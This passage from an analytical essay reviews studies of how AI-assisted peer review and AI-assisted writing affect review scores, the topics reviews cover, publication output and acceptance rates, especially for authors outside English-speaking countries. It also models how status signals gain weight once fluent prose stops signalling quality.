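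Other models' scores vary more. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had several models review each of ten papers ten times. The standard deviation of the scores for the same paper was about 0.5 points for four of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Human reviewers' scores also vary. Using the variances that Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS 2014, the difference between two people's scores for the same paper has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, or √(2 × (0.24 + 1.27)). If a model's scores for a paper have a standard deviation of 0.5 across runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.7. It would be fairer to compare the model with one person reviewing the same paper twice without remembering the first time, but that is hard to arrange.

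Steady scores are useful only if they distinguish good papers from bad. GPT-4o's scores were fairly consistent, but they fell between 6 and 7 and so gave authors and chairs almost no information about a paper's quality. Agreement between AI reviewers can be misleading for the same reason. *Position*, an ICML paper that opposes AI-generated reviews, compares them with human reviews from ICLR 2026 and describes a "hivemind effect", in which AI reviewers agree too much both about the same paper and across papers. When three reviewers who used the same model agree, they may all be repeating that model's opinion, whereas human reviewers who agree have usually reached their views separately.

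### What the reviews discuss

AI also changes what reviews are about. Gartenberg and colleagues have the best-controlled evidence because, as editors of *Organization Science*, they know who wrote each review. They could compare reviews of the same manuscript while accounting for each reviewer's habits, such as always asking about theory.

They counted words associated with five topics: theory, contribution, clarity, data and empirical methods. Going from a fully human review to a fully AI-generated one raised the share of theory words by 0.25 standard deviations and lowered the share of data words by 0.28. The other three topics and review length did not change significantly. The AI reviews were 2.4 standard deviations harder to read on a common readability scale and used more jargon and abstract nouns. In a plot of the topics in each review, the 118 reviews with AI scores above 70% covered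 a narrower range than human ones.

The measure is crude because the theory list includes words like "framework" and "mechanism", which a model may use in any context, so part of the shift could be in vocabulary rather than in the criticism itself. The readability score is also limited, since it doesn't distinguish precise technical sentences from pompous ones. Still, a difference of 2.4 standard deviations is very large, and authors who receive such a review have to work out what the reviewer wants.

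These reviews had no detectable effect on whether the journal rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues estimate that replacing human reviews with fully AI-generated ones would raise the rejection rate by 4.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 17. They think editors probably ignore such reviews and rely on their own judgment or on the human reviewers. An author who has to answer the review cannot ignore it as easily.

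In *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 188,198 reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS between 2016 and 2025. They trained a program to label each sentence with one of eight functions, such as summarising the paper or judging its originality, soundness or clarity. After ChatGPT's release, reviews became longer and more fluent. They contained more summary and more comments on surface clarity, but less on originality and whether others could replicate the work. These changes were clearest among reviewers with low confidence in their assessments, and were stronger when the team compared AI-assisted reviews with others.

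Part of the change over time may come from conferences revising their review forms, since reviewers write summaries when a form asks for them. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar reviews have become, notes that ICLR's 2023 form by itself increased the overlap between reviews that year. Form changes are less of a problem when comparing AI-assisted reviews with others, but reviewers may turn to a model when they know little about a paper's topic and would have had little to say about its originality anyway.

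Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, who had eight AI models from different companies review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. The combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. Together, the eight models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to human ratings. The study gave the models no credit for problems that only they had found, so it measures how well they can replace human reviewers, not how useful they are alongside them.

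The strongest evidence on the other side is in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). King and Worthington took reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good, all written by well-paid experts, and found AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons whose results conflict with each other. At the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reports on 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written, and preferred the AI reviews on five of seven criteria.

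These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate what a model can do from how reviewers use it. King and Worthington set out to compare AI reviews at their best with human ones. Reviewers at *Organization Science* used whatever tools they chose from 2022 onwards, including early and weak ones, and some presumably wanted to finish as quickly as possible. An author submitting to a conference is more likely to get a review like those at *Organization Science*, at least while organisers let reviewers choose their own tools and prompts.

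### Why records and trials can disagree

Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores between ICML's two policies on reviewers' use of AI, but AI-assisted reviews could still be more generous. A bonus of 0.25 points on ICLR's scale of 1 to 10 is equivalent to about 0.14 points on ICML's scale of 1 to 6, and the trial doesn't rule out an effect of AI text well above that size.

The records may also overstate the effect of AI. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. Busy or inexperienced reviewers may be more likely to use a model and also more likely to avoid harsh scores, so they would have been lenient even without AI. Sharma and colleagues could not check this by comparing each person's reviews with and without AI, because ICLR does not publish reviewers' names. They also saw only the final scores, after reviewers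 had read the authors' replies and one another's comments, although they cite evidence that 75–81% of reviews do not change at that stage.

The records could also understate the effect. Detection errors put some AI-assisted reviews in the human group and some human reviews in the AI group, which makes the two groups look more alike. The AI-assisted group combines reviewers who had AI polish a sentence with reviewers who had it write the whole review, so the average of 0.25 could hide a large effect among the latter.

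Finally, these studies measure a paper's quality by another human reviewer's opinion, so they show only that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards papers that a human reviewer disliked, which may not be weak. If people share a prejudice against a kind of paper and models do not, AI-assisted reviews will appear too lenient towards it.

### What this could mean for an unusual paper

That distinction matters most for papers with an unfamiliar method, question or style, which some reviewers may dismiss and others admire. Nobody seems to have tested how AI-assisted reviews treat such papers, so the reviews' effect on them has to be inferred from the findings above.

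Compressed scores can hide strong support for an unusual paper, though they do not penalise it directly. Suppose four reviewers give a divisive paper 8, 8, 3 and 3, and a conventional one 6, 6, 5 and 5. Both average 5.5. If one of the four, chosen at random, instead submits the 6.5 that a model gives to everything, the expected average of both papers rises by 0.25. If all four do this, both papers get 6.5, and the area chair can no longer see that two reviewers thought the divisive paper exceptional. The chair then has to rely on something else, which might be a careful reading or how familiar each paper looks.

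A score that is the same for every paper also increases the role of chance. With Cortes and Lawrence's variances, the opinion that reviewers share accounts for 80% of the variation in the average of four scores, after adjusting for generosity. If one of the four scores is the same for every paper, that share falls to 75%, and if two are, it falls to 67%.

Lenient scoring could help a good paper that a human reviewer had misunderstood. It would also raise the scores of many papers that deserved low ones, and if the conference still accepts about the same share, the threshold for acceptance rises. The misunderstood paper then needs someone to explain why it is better than the others. AI-assisted reviews are less likely to include that explanation if they contain less about originality.

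The risk would be greater if models made the decisions. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) works through an extreme case in which every paper must pass an AI referee. The referee accepts papers that agree with its own answer to a question, and accepts dissenting papers with probability *r*, whether or not they are right. Suppose its answer is wrong, and there is only one alternative. A share *s* of papers, written with AI, repeat the wrong answer. The authors of the rest do original research and are right with probability *q*. Correct papers then make up (1 − *s*)*qr* of all submissions that get through, and wrong ones make up *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*). The correct papers are in the majority only if

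*s* < 1 − 1 / (*q*(1 + *r*))

If original research is right 80% of the time and the referee accepts all dissenting papers, the literature reaches the right answer as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers are written with AI. If the referee accepts half of the dissenting papers, the limit is about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the literature repeats the referee's mistake even when nobody writes with AI.

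No large conference gives a model this power, and a good model might respond more to evidence than a tired specialist defending an old theory. The important quantity is *r*, which organisers could estimate for both models and human reviewers. They could take past papers that contradicted the accepted view and later proved right, and compare the original reviewers' verdicts with those of models trained before the outcome was known.

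## Whether writing with AI helps outsiders get accepted

Writing with AI could change both how many papers authors submit and what share of those papers is accepted. Authors who start writing with AI produce more papers, and the increase seems to be largest outside English-speaking countries. But at *Organization Science*, which has published its decisions broken down by AI use, papers with a lot of AI text do worse, and outsiders who use AI do not catch up.

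### Output after authors adopt AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written, and counted an author as an AI adopter from the first month in which one of their abstracts exceeded a set threshold. They then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar non-adopters. They excluded the core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway, so the results do not cover most machine learning researchers.

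To approximate who writes in a second language, the team used authors' names and the location of their institutions. These are the estimated increases in output after adoption:

| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 43.0% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

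The 43.0% may be a mistake, since a caption in Kusumegi and colleagues' paper gives 37.7% for this group and 43.0% for everyone with an East Asian name. With either figure, the group most likely to write in a second language had the larger increase on every server. But preprints are unreviewed, so these figures measure how much people write, not how much gets accepted.

The size of the increases is disputed. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, show that dating an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper creates an apparent rise in output even if AI has no effect. By definition, the month before that paper contains no flagged papers. Months with more papers are more likely to include a flagged one, so months without one tend to have fewer papers, and an ordinary month afterwards looks like an increase.

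If an author's output varies at random around a constant average (a Poisson distribution) and the detector flags each paper with probability *p*, expected output in the month before adoption is only 1 − *p* times the average. The apparent rise is therefore

1 / (1 − *p*) − 1

With *p* = 0.2, output seems to rise by 25% even though nothing has changed. Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and found an average rise of about 43% using the AI detector. When they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", which has nothing to do with AI, they found a rise of about 45%.

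This bias could also create a false difference between groups. If the detector flagged 15% of one group's papers and 30% of another's, the formula would give apparent gains of 18% and 43%. Authors outside English-speaking countries seem to use AI more. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) reports this trend, and *Organization Science* has the same pattern. Part of their larger gain may therefore reflect how often they use AI rather than how much it helps them.

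In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, 14.7%, and found that output after adoption was still about 13% higher with the real detector than with random flags. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared their output in the first halves of 2022 and 2024, which avoids the quiet month. Output rose by 17.3%, or by 25.1% with a stricter threshold for AI use, but this comparison had no control group, so the rise could include general growth. A third method compared adopters with a group that included later adopters and gave an increase of about 7%. They consider this a lower bound because the later adopters' own gains shrink the difference.

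These estimates suggest that the increase is probably real but smaller than first reported. In their reply, Kusumegi and colleagues defend the existence and direction of the association, but not its size. They do not repeat the comparison between groups of authors, so nobody has yet shown how much of the larger gain for authors in Asia remains after the correction.

### Published papers and revisions

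A study of journal articles comes closer to measuring acceptance. In *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025, revised October 2026), Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch followed 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025. They classed half as AI-assisted writers because words typical of AI had become more common in those researchers' titles and abstracts since ChatGPT's release. They matched each one with a researcher who had a similar earlier record but no such change.

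In 2025 the AI-assisted writers published 72% more than their matches, relative to the difference in 2022. The gain was 97% in countries whose languages are distant from English, such as China, Japan and Turkey, and 57% in English-speaking countries. It was 82% for researchers within seven years of their first publication and 64% for more senior ones. Average journal prestige rose by about 2.3% for authors in the countries with distant languages and did not rise for those in English-speaking countries. If these estimates are right, outsiders are getting more papers through peer review, at journals at least as prestigious as before.

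The 72% estimate is probably too high, though. As Filimonovic and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier has more text in which to detect AI words when an author publishes more. Suppose that one paper in five contains such a word and that an author used none before ChatGPT. This author would have a 20% chance of being classified as an AI user after one new paper, but a 59% chance after four (1 − 0.8⁴). Some people would therefore count as AI users because they had published a lot, even if AI had not helped them. Classifying authors using only their single-authored papers lowered the estimate to 52% but did not remove the problem.

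The sample also leaves out anyone who first published after ChatGPT's release or stopped publishing before it, so it misses many newcomers, including people who tried AI and never got a paper accepted. Journal databases do not record rejections, so the team could not tell whether each paper's chances of acceptance had improved.

The causal evidence is better for AI feedback than for AI writing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 31,020 preprints posted to arXiv in the first half of 2024. The team emailed AI-generated comments on a random half of the papers to their authors. The comments covered the research as well as the title and grammar. Within a month, authors who received them had posted 12.6% more revised versions than the control group.

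Revisions increased by 19.9% among papers with no author in an English-speaking country, and hardly at all among the rest. The increase was also larger for teams with shorter careers and less-cited work. This fits the view that AI gives outsiders advice that insiders get from colleagues. But the average effect was only one extra revision for every 200 papers, and the control group received no email, so a reminder alone may have prompted some of the revisions. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether the revised papers were more likely to be accepted.

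### Complex prose as a sign of quality

To test whether fluent writing loses its value once AI can supply it, Kusumegi and colleagues used the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Raising the average word length from 1.9 to 2.1 syllables lowers the score by 17 points, even if the meaning stays the same. The team reversed the score to measure complexity. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

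More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without detectable AI text, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern.

Publication by June 2024 is a crude measure of quality. A paper posted in early 2023 had well over a year to get through review, while one posted in May 2024 had a few weeks. Kusumegi and colleagues adjusted for the month and field, but a good paper still under review at a slow journal counts as unpublished. The ICLR result is useful because it does not depend on publication delays.

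The reversal could arise simply because papers that rely heavily on AI are weaker on average, so it does not show that complex wording causes them to fail. Among AI-assisted papers, complexity may mostly indicate how much of the text the model wrote. A model adds long words to any text, whereas a person usually has to understand the subject to write a dense but precise abstract. At *Organization Science*, abstracts with higher AI scores were also harder to read (the correlation between AI score and readability was about −0.4).

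If readers stop treating sophisticated prose as evidence of quality, plain or awkward English may count less against an outsider's good paper. But editors still have to decide which papers deserve attention. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would take away some of what outsiders gain from fluent English.

### Decisions at Organization Science

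The editors of *Organization Science* could compare submissions with their outcomes, including rejections that no public database records. A paper first has to get past a deputy editor and then a senior editor, either of whom can desk-reject it. Those that go to reviewers are then rejected or invited back after revision. Gartenberg and colleagues report these outcomes for papers submitted between ChatGPT's release and February 2026:

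| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise | Sent to review, no outcome listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 97 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 58 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 48 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 46 |

Papers with a little AI text were accepted slightly more often than those with almost none (13.1% versus 11.9%), but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Papers that scored above 30% for AI text did much worse.

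The last column, calculated from the other figures, suggests that the gap in invitations is somewhat exaggerated. Among the papers sent to review, almost a third of those in the top AI group had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 6% of those in the lowest group. Most were presumably still waiting for a decision. If the waiting papers eventually succeed at the same rate as the others in their group, the final shares invited to revise will be about 12.7% in the lowest group and 4.7% in the top group, a ratio of 2.7 instead of nearly four.

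To separate AI use from authors' location, Gartenberg and colleagues fitted a regression to 6,724 papers submitted since January 2021. It allows for differences between editors and between quarters of the year:

chance of desk rejection = 0.282 + 0.191*A* + 0.322*N* − 0.006*AN* − 0.023*R*

*A* is the abstract's AI score from 0 to 1. *N* is 1 if every author works at an institution outside the English-speaking countries, and 0 otherwise. *R* is readability, in standard deviations above the average. A similar regression covers rejection after review, without the readability term. Together they give these estimates, with readability at its average:

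| | Desk-rejected | Rejected after review |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, at least one author in an English-speaking country | 28% | 69% |
| Fully AI-written, at least one author in an English-speaking country | 47% | 80% |
| Human-written, all authors elsewhere | 60% | 79% |
| Fully AI-written, all authors elsewhere | 79% | 76% |

Without AI, a team based wholly outside the English-speaking countries faces a desk-rejection rate 32 percentage points higher. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the topic, theory, methods and writing style. A fully AI-written abstract is associated with a desk-rejection rate about 19 points higher for both kinds of team. The combined term (−0.006*AN*) is close to zero, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.09 to 0.08, whereas it would be clearly negative if AI were helping to close the gap.

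After review, the combined term is −0.143, and this time it is statistically significant. AI text is associated with a rejection rate 11 percentage points higher for teams that include an author in an English-speaking country, but about 4 points lower for other teams. Reviewers may be more willing to accept AI text from authors who plausibly needed help with English, but double-blind review should make such authors harder to recognise.

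Desk rejection is another possible explanation. If editors reject 79% of fully AI-written papers from teams outside English-speaking countries, but only 28% of human-written papers from teams within them, the remaining AI-written papers have passed a much stricter screening and may be better papers. The regression also appears to count papers still awaiting a decision as not rejected, which could make AI-written papers look more successful than they are.

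Even if the better result after review is real, it does not make up for the desk rejections. For teams with no author in an English-speaking country, multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives about an 8% chance of acceptance for a human-written paper and 5% for a fully AI-written one. For teams with an author in an English-speaking country, the figures are 22% and 10%.

Gartenberg and colleagues also conclude that AI brings little benefit to newcomers, but no table in the paper or its appendix compares decisions on newcomers' papers with and without AI. The appendix does report how much newcomers use it. Gartenberg and colleagues counted each team's submissions to the journal over the previous 15 years and found that teams with fewer were only slightly more likely to submit abstracts scoring above 70% for AI use. Having one standard deviation fewer past submissions was associated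 with a 0.4 percentage point higher share of such abstracts. The share was 4.2 points higher for teams based wholly outside the English-speaking countries. The measure also counts an established professor who has never submitted to this journal as a newcomer.

### Selection or an effect of AI

Papers with a lot of AI text may be rejected more often because AI made them worse, or because authors with weaker papers use it more. To help distinguish these explanations, Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using 2,447 papers by first authors who had submitted at least twice. Before they accounted for the author, a fully AI-written abstract was associated with a desk-rejection rate 25.2 percentage points higher. Within each author's papers, the difference fell to 5.5 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The differences in rejection after review and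 in overall rejection were also no longer significant.

This suggests that much of the difference comes from differences between authors. But the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 17 points, so AI could still have a substantial effect. The comparison also excludes everyone who submitted only once, including many of the newcomers whose chances are in question.

Comparing papers by the same author does not remove all selection effects. Authors may use AI most on the projects they care about least, or when a deadline is close. Those papers would do worse even if the AI text did no harm. Some of them might have done even worse without AI.

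*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI first drafts of abstracts describing the same research. The researchers took 45 published computer science papers and gave 297 people either the original abstract or one that GPT-4o had written from the same findings. The participants edited the abstracts for an imaginary conference and earned a bonus if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one. Three reviewers judged each edited abstract against the original, without knowing whether GPT-4o had written the first draft.

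Whether a person or an AI wrote the first draft made no significant difference to the reviewers' decisions. Among authors who knew that AI had written their draft, those who edited it carefully were more likely to have it accepted. This fits the journal's finding that papers with a little AI text do well. But all the research had already passed peer review, and no reviewer judged a whole paper. English was the registered first language of 88.5% of the authors, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who use AI to overcome a language barrier.

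AI could still reduce an author's chances of acceptance. Fully AI-written abstracts score about one standard deviation lower on readability than the same person's human-written ones, though according to the desk-rejection regression, that would raise the chance of desk rejection by only about 2 percentage points. Chances could fall further if authors accept a model's argument without checking it, or if readers distrust the model's style. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors probably did not recognise most of the text as AI-written, but they did not test this.

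Some papers would not have been written without AI. If AI lets a second-language author finish a project they would otherwise have abandoned, a 5% chance of acceptance is an improvement for that author, though reviewing the paper may still be a bad use of reviewers' time.

A more direct test of whether AI reduces outsiders' disadvantage would be to compare the gap between the two kinds of team before and after ChatGPT's release. If the gap narrowed, AI might have helped outsiders even though heavily AI-written papers did badly. The journal's records go back far enough for this comparison, but the regressions combine papers from both periods and give a single 32-point gap.

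### More papers with a lower chance each

Outsiders can publish more papers while each one has a lower chance of acceptance. Suppose a journal accepts 100 papers a year. After authors adopt AI, insiders submit 20% more and outsiders 70% more, but the journal has no more space:

| | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders before AI | 600 | 72 | 12.0% |
| Insiders after AI | 720 | 65 | 9.0% |
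| Outsiders before AI | 400 | 28 | 7.0% |
| Outsiders after AI | 680 | 35 | 5.1% |

In this invented example, outsiders publish 25% more papers, and their share of the journal rises from 28% to 35%. This gain comes entirely from submitting more papers. A study that counted publications would correctly find that AI had helped outsiders, but an editor looking at decisions would also be right to find that their acceptance rate had fallen by about a quarter, almost the same drop as for insiders.

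An author whose output is multiplied by *m* gets more papers accepted as long as their acceptance rate falls by less than 1 − 1/*m*. An author who writes 17% more papers breaks even if the rate falls by about 15%, and one who writes 89% more breaks even if it falls by 47%. The difference at *Organization Science* between papers with little AI text and those above 70% is larger than either of these falls. An author whose chances fell from 12.7% to 4.7% would need to submit 2.7 times as many papers to break even. Most authors probably face a smaller fall, since much of that difference seems to reflect who uses AI, and those who use it lightly may face none.

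Rejected papers can also be published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that their journal had turned down and found that 1.9% of those with AI scores above 70% had been published, compared with 0.8% of those with scores below 15%. The first figure represents only about eight papers, none in a leading journal. Such publications may still benefit an author whose university counts every publication, but they don't help one who needs to publish in a selective journal.

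Someone with a single paper to submit, such as a doctoral student, doesn't benefit from AI's boost to output and faces only the lower acceptance rate caused by the surge in submissions.

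## Judging papers by style, and whom it hurts

Editors and reviewers reject papers with a lot of AI text more often than other papers. Those papers may be weaker, but readers may also distrust the way they sound. Readers can treat almost any feature of wording as a style cue, a sign of who wrote a text, how they wrote it, or how good the work is. Lepp and Smith measured how ICLR reviewers criticised the writing of authors from different regions, then interviewed people who review and submit there.

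### Criticism of writing at ICLR

Lepp and Smith collected the review criteria of 56 highly ranked publications in science and engineering and found that 83 of the 504 items (16%) concerned clarity. Criticising unclear prose is therefore part of a reviewer's job, and the question is whether reviewers criticise some authors for it more than others.

The pair analysed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2024. They trained a program on sentences that graduate students had labelled by hand, and used it to sort every sentence by what it judged (clarity, accuracy, novelty and so on) and by whether it was praise or criticism. An average review had 29 sentences, about two of which criticised the writing. They then fitted this model:

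*Y*_mr = α + β*X*_m + γ*Z*_mr + *u*_m + ε_mr

*Y* is the score that reviewer *r* gave manuscript *m*, or the number of sentences criticising or praising its writing. *X* includes the share of authors whose earliest listed institution is in a given region. *Z* covers the review's length and its other praise and criticism, and *u* allows for differences between manuscripts. β is therefore the gap between groups of authors among reviews that otherwise make similar points. These are the estimates, in standard deviations:

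| Share of authors in | Score, before ChatGPT | Score, after | Criticism of writing, before | Criticism of writing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | −0.038 | −0.015 | 0.026 | 0.005* |
| China | −0.031 | −0.003* | 0.021 | 0.007* |
| Countries whose applicants need an English test | −0.042 | −0.026 | 0.022 | 0.011 |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The shares seem to be in standard deviations too. If so, a paper whose authors were all from Asian institutions scored about 0.18 points lower before ChatGPT than one with no such authors, on a scale of 1 to 10, and about 0.07 points lower afterwards. It also received one extra sentence criticising its writing for every five reviews before ChatGPT, and one for every 27 afterwards.

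Gaps this small can still matter near the threshold for acceptance. Sharma and colleagues fitted a model of ICLR decisions in which one extra point multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 28. A deficit of 0.18 points would then reduce an even chance to about 36%, and a deficit of 0.07 points to about 44%.

Lepp and Smith call the gap bias, but they had no independent measure of the papers' clarity. Reviewers may have criticised some papers more because they were harder to follow. This is a weaker explanation for the gap in scores, which remains after allowing for the other points in each review. But the model counts critical sentences without weighing how serious they are, so it could miss real differences in quality. It could also understate bias, because a prejudiced reviewer may find more fault with the experiments too.

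They describe the change after ChatGPT as muted and mostly not significant, because the error bars for the two periods overlap, but two estimates can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap. Comparing the published estimates directly shows that the score gap fell significantly for both Asia and China, as did the criticism gap for Asia. All six gaps in the table shrank, by about 40% to 90%. Praise changed less, and papers from China still received less praise for their writing than other papers, by almost as much as before. Reviewers may have stopped noticing errors without starting to admire the prose.

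The true change may be larger still. The "after" group contains 42,387 reviews, but ICLR 2024 had only 28,028. The others apparently come from ICLR 2023, whose authors submitted their papers in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. But AI writing tools may not explain the whole change, because research from these regions may have improved and some of the later reviews were themselves AI-assisted.

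### What reviewers infer from style

Between November 2023 and August 2024, Lepp interviewed 13 authors and reviewers whose first language is not English, and one area chair who had been involved with ICLR since its founding. Reviewers said they took wrong tenses, missing plurals and long, clumsy sentences as signs that an author was writing in a second language. Several also judged the quality of the science by where they thought the author came from. One reviewer, himself from China, said he marked papers more harshly if he thought the authors were Chinese, because studying computer science at an elite university requires a certain level of English. In his own papers, he avoided phrases that he took as signs of a Chinese author.

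ChatGPT removed many of these signs, but reviewers found others. One said that a paper written mostly in "GPT-style" left a negative impression, because second-language authors use the tool more and are less likely to notice its odd phrases. Another said that grammatical errors reduced her trust in a paper, then realised that AI-like wording did too. She summed this up as "Damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" Reviewers also drew conclusions from the absence of AI style. One took concise prose and confident jargon as signs of a native speaker or an experienced researcher.

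Authors know about these inferences and edit their text to avoid them, which uses up some of the time AI saves. One said, "you cannot sound like GPT." AI can also replace help from colleagues. One author said a supervisor and senior students used to rewrite the text, but now give only general comments and leave the author to correct the language. This weakens the argument that AI gives outsiders the help insiders get from friends, at least for authors who already had some of that help.

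One interviewee associated large teams of junior researchers in China with papers that have a huge number of experiments and little intellectual interest. A reader who shares this view could still guess where such a paper came from, even after a language model has polished its English.

Interviews with fourteen volunteers cannot show how common these habits are, and they did not measure whether a bad impression lowered a score. Most of the people who admitted to using these cues write in a second language themselves, so this is not simply a case of native speakers excluding everyone else. An experiment could measure the effect by giving reviewers the same research in fluent human prose, flawed English or AI-polished English, and asking them to score the paper and guess who wrote it.

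### Why a failing signal gives status more weight

If fluent prose no longer distinguishes careful authors from careless ones, readers may look for something else that does. A simple model shows why status is a likely choice. Suppose that the quality of papers varies around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. A reader sees two imperfect signals of a paper's quality, its prose and its authors' affiliation. Each equals the true quality plus random noise, with variance σ_p² for prose and σ_a² for affiliation. If everything follows a normal distribution, the reader's best estimate is

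(prose / σ_p² + affiliation / σ_a²) / (1 + 1/σ_p² + 1/σ_a²)

A noisier signal therefore gets less weight, and when both signals are poor, the reader's estimate stays close to the average paper. If the noise variance is 1 for prose and 4 for affiliation, the denominator is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, and the weight on affiliation is 0.25 / 2.25, or 11%. If AI raises the noise variance of prose to 9, the denominator falls to about 1.36 and the weight on affiliation rises to 18%.

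| Weight on | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 44% | 8% |
| Affiliation | 11% | 18% |
| The average paper | 44% | 73% |

Affiliation is no more informative than before, but the reader has less else to go on. To see who loses, take three authors of equally good papers. The prose signal is 1 for fluent English and 0 for imperfect English, and the affiliation signal is 1 for a famous institution and −1 for an obscure one. After AI, everyone's English is fluent. These are the reader's estimates:

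| Author | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insider with fluent English | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Outsider with fluent English | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Outsider with imperfect English | −0.11 | −0.10 |

The outsider who needed help with English gains almost nothing in absolute terms, but trails the insider by 0.37 instead of 0.67, which is an improvement when papers compete for a limited number of places. The outsider who already wrote well loses the most. Good prose had helped make up for an obscure institution, and the gap between that author and the insider grows from 0.22 to 0.37. AI could therefore help some outsiders and harm others through the same mechanism.

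Careful reading would undo the shift. If the reader also studies the methods and gets a third signal with a noise variance of 1, the weight on affiliation falls back to just under 11%. Reviewers who are short of time are least able to read this carefully.

Under double-blind review, reviewers who can't identify the authors have to rely on the average paper or on guesses. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) describes how the value of an author's reputation can change even if reviewers don't know who the author is. If a journal runs out of reviewers and rejects papers unread, a rejection no longer implies that a paper is bad. Readers outside the journal then learn less from the fact that a paper wasn't accepted, and may have more reason to consider who wrote it.

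### Evidence from journals and job applications

Kusumegi and colleagues predict a shift towards status markers but did not test for one. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) suggests a way to test this. It compares the relationship between reputation and ratings at ICLR in two groups: papers that reviewers could link to their authors through a preprint, and papers that stayed anonymous. Researchers could make this comparison separately for the years before and after ChatGPT. If reputation came to matter more only when reviewers could identify the authors, better research by famous authors would be a less likely explanation.

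The closest existing test comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers submit a short letter and a price. Employers also see a reputation score from past jobs. The researchers had a language model grade how well each letter was tailored to the job, and estimated how much employers would pay for a better letter or a better reputation. An increase of one standard deviation was worth as much to a worker as cutting the price by these amounts:

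| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Better-tailored letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Higher reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |

The signal model predicts this pattern. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among letters written with the platform's AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored, and among all later hires, a tailored letter no longer predicted a good result. Reputation predicted good results about as well as before, so its greater value to employers probably came from letters becoming less informative.

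Other things also changed on the platform between the two periods. For example, employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job instead of 12, which could make them rely more on a quick indicator. Reputation there is a record of past customers' ratings, which is more like a publication record than an affiliation with a famous university. Employers always see it, whereas most machine learning reviewers are not supposed to know who the authors are.

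Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Workers' visible characteristics, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were a poor replacement for letters. The equivalent loss in peer review would be good papers by people with no track record.

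*Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned about the use of language models put more value on good letters written by people. A similar response in peer review would reward human prose instead of status, but it would also favour authors who can write good English unaided. In Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that polished writing can reveal ability more clearly than before if able people gain more from AI than others do.

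A tool can benefit its users even as it makes letters less informative. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also studied Freelancer.com and found that access to the AI tool made callbacks more likely. Letters by weaker writers improved the most. An outsider may therefore be right to use AI even if outsiders as a group would be better off if fluent prose had kept its value.

### How often detectors are wrong

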